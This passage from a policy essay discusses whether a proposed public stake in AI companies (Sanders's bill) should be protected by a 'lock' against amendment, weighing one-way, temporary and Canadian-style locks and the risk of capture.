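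Locks also make mistakes harder to fix. Sanders's bill contains a reporting rule that, read literally, covers nobody, and it gives all seven commissioners terms that end together. Congress could correct both with a short amendment, but under a Canadian-style lock it might first need the consent of 34 states. A fund's managers can also use the lock to resist outsiders. When a Canadian bill proposed new rules on corporate responsibility, the pension board called the rules unnecessary and asked whether they required the consent of two-thirds of the provinces, according to openparliament.ca. The question may have been legally sound, but it also helped the board resist a new duty.

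Defenders of locks can answer that a lock need not restrict every change equally. It could bar a president from gaining new votes, directing the public's representatives or buying more shares, while letting any later majority in Congress sell the shares, give them to citizens or remove their votes. Voters could still end public ownership, but no administration could use it to gain more control over the companies without wider consent. The reporting rule and other minor provisions could stay outside the lock.

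This one-way lock has a drawback for people who want the public to oversee AI companies. A Congress hostile to public ownership could sell the shares in a year, and a later one might have to pay far more to buy them back. Supporters of Sanders's bill could reasonably complain that the lock limits government interference in companies but doesn't stop a government from abandoning oversight. The sale can also be a form of capture if an administration sells cheaply to its allies, so the lock should at least require an open sale to many buyers, as the Intel agreement does.

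The lock could also be temporary. Congress and the company might agree that nobody can expand the government's powers for ten years without the guardian's consent, and that an ordinary majority can rewrite the rules after that. Ten years would cover at least two presidential elections, so the stake's designers could not know who would be in office when the lock ended.
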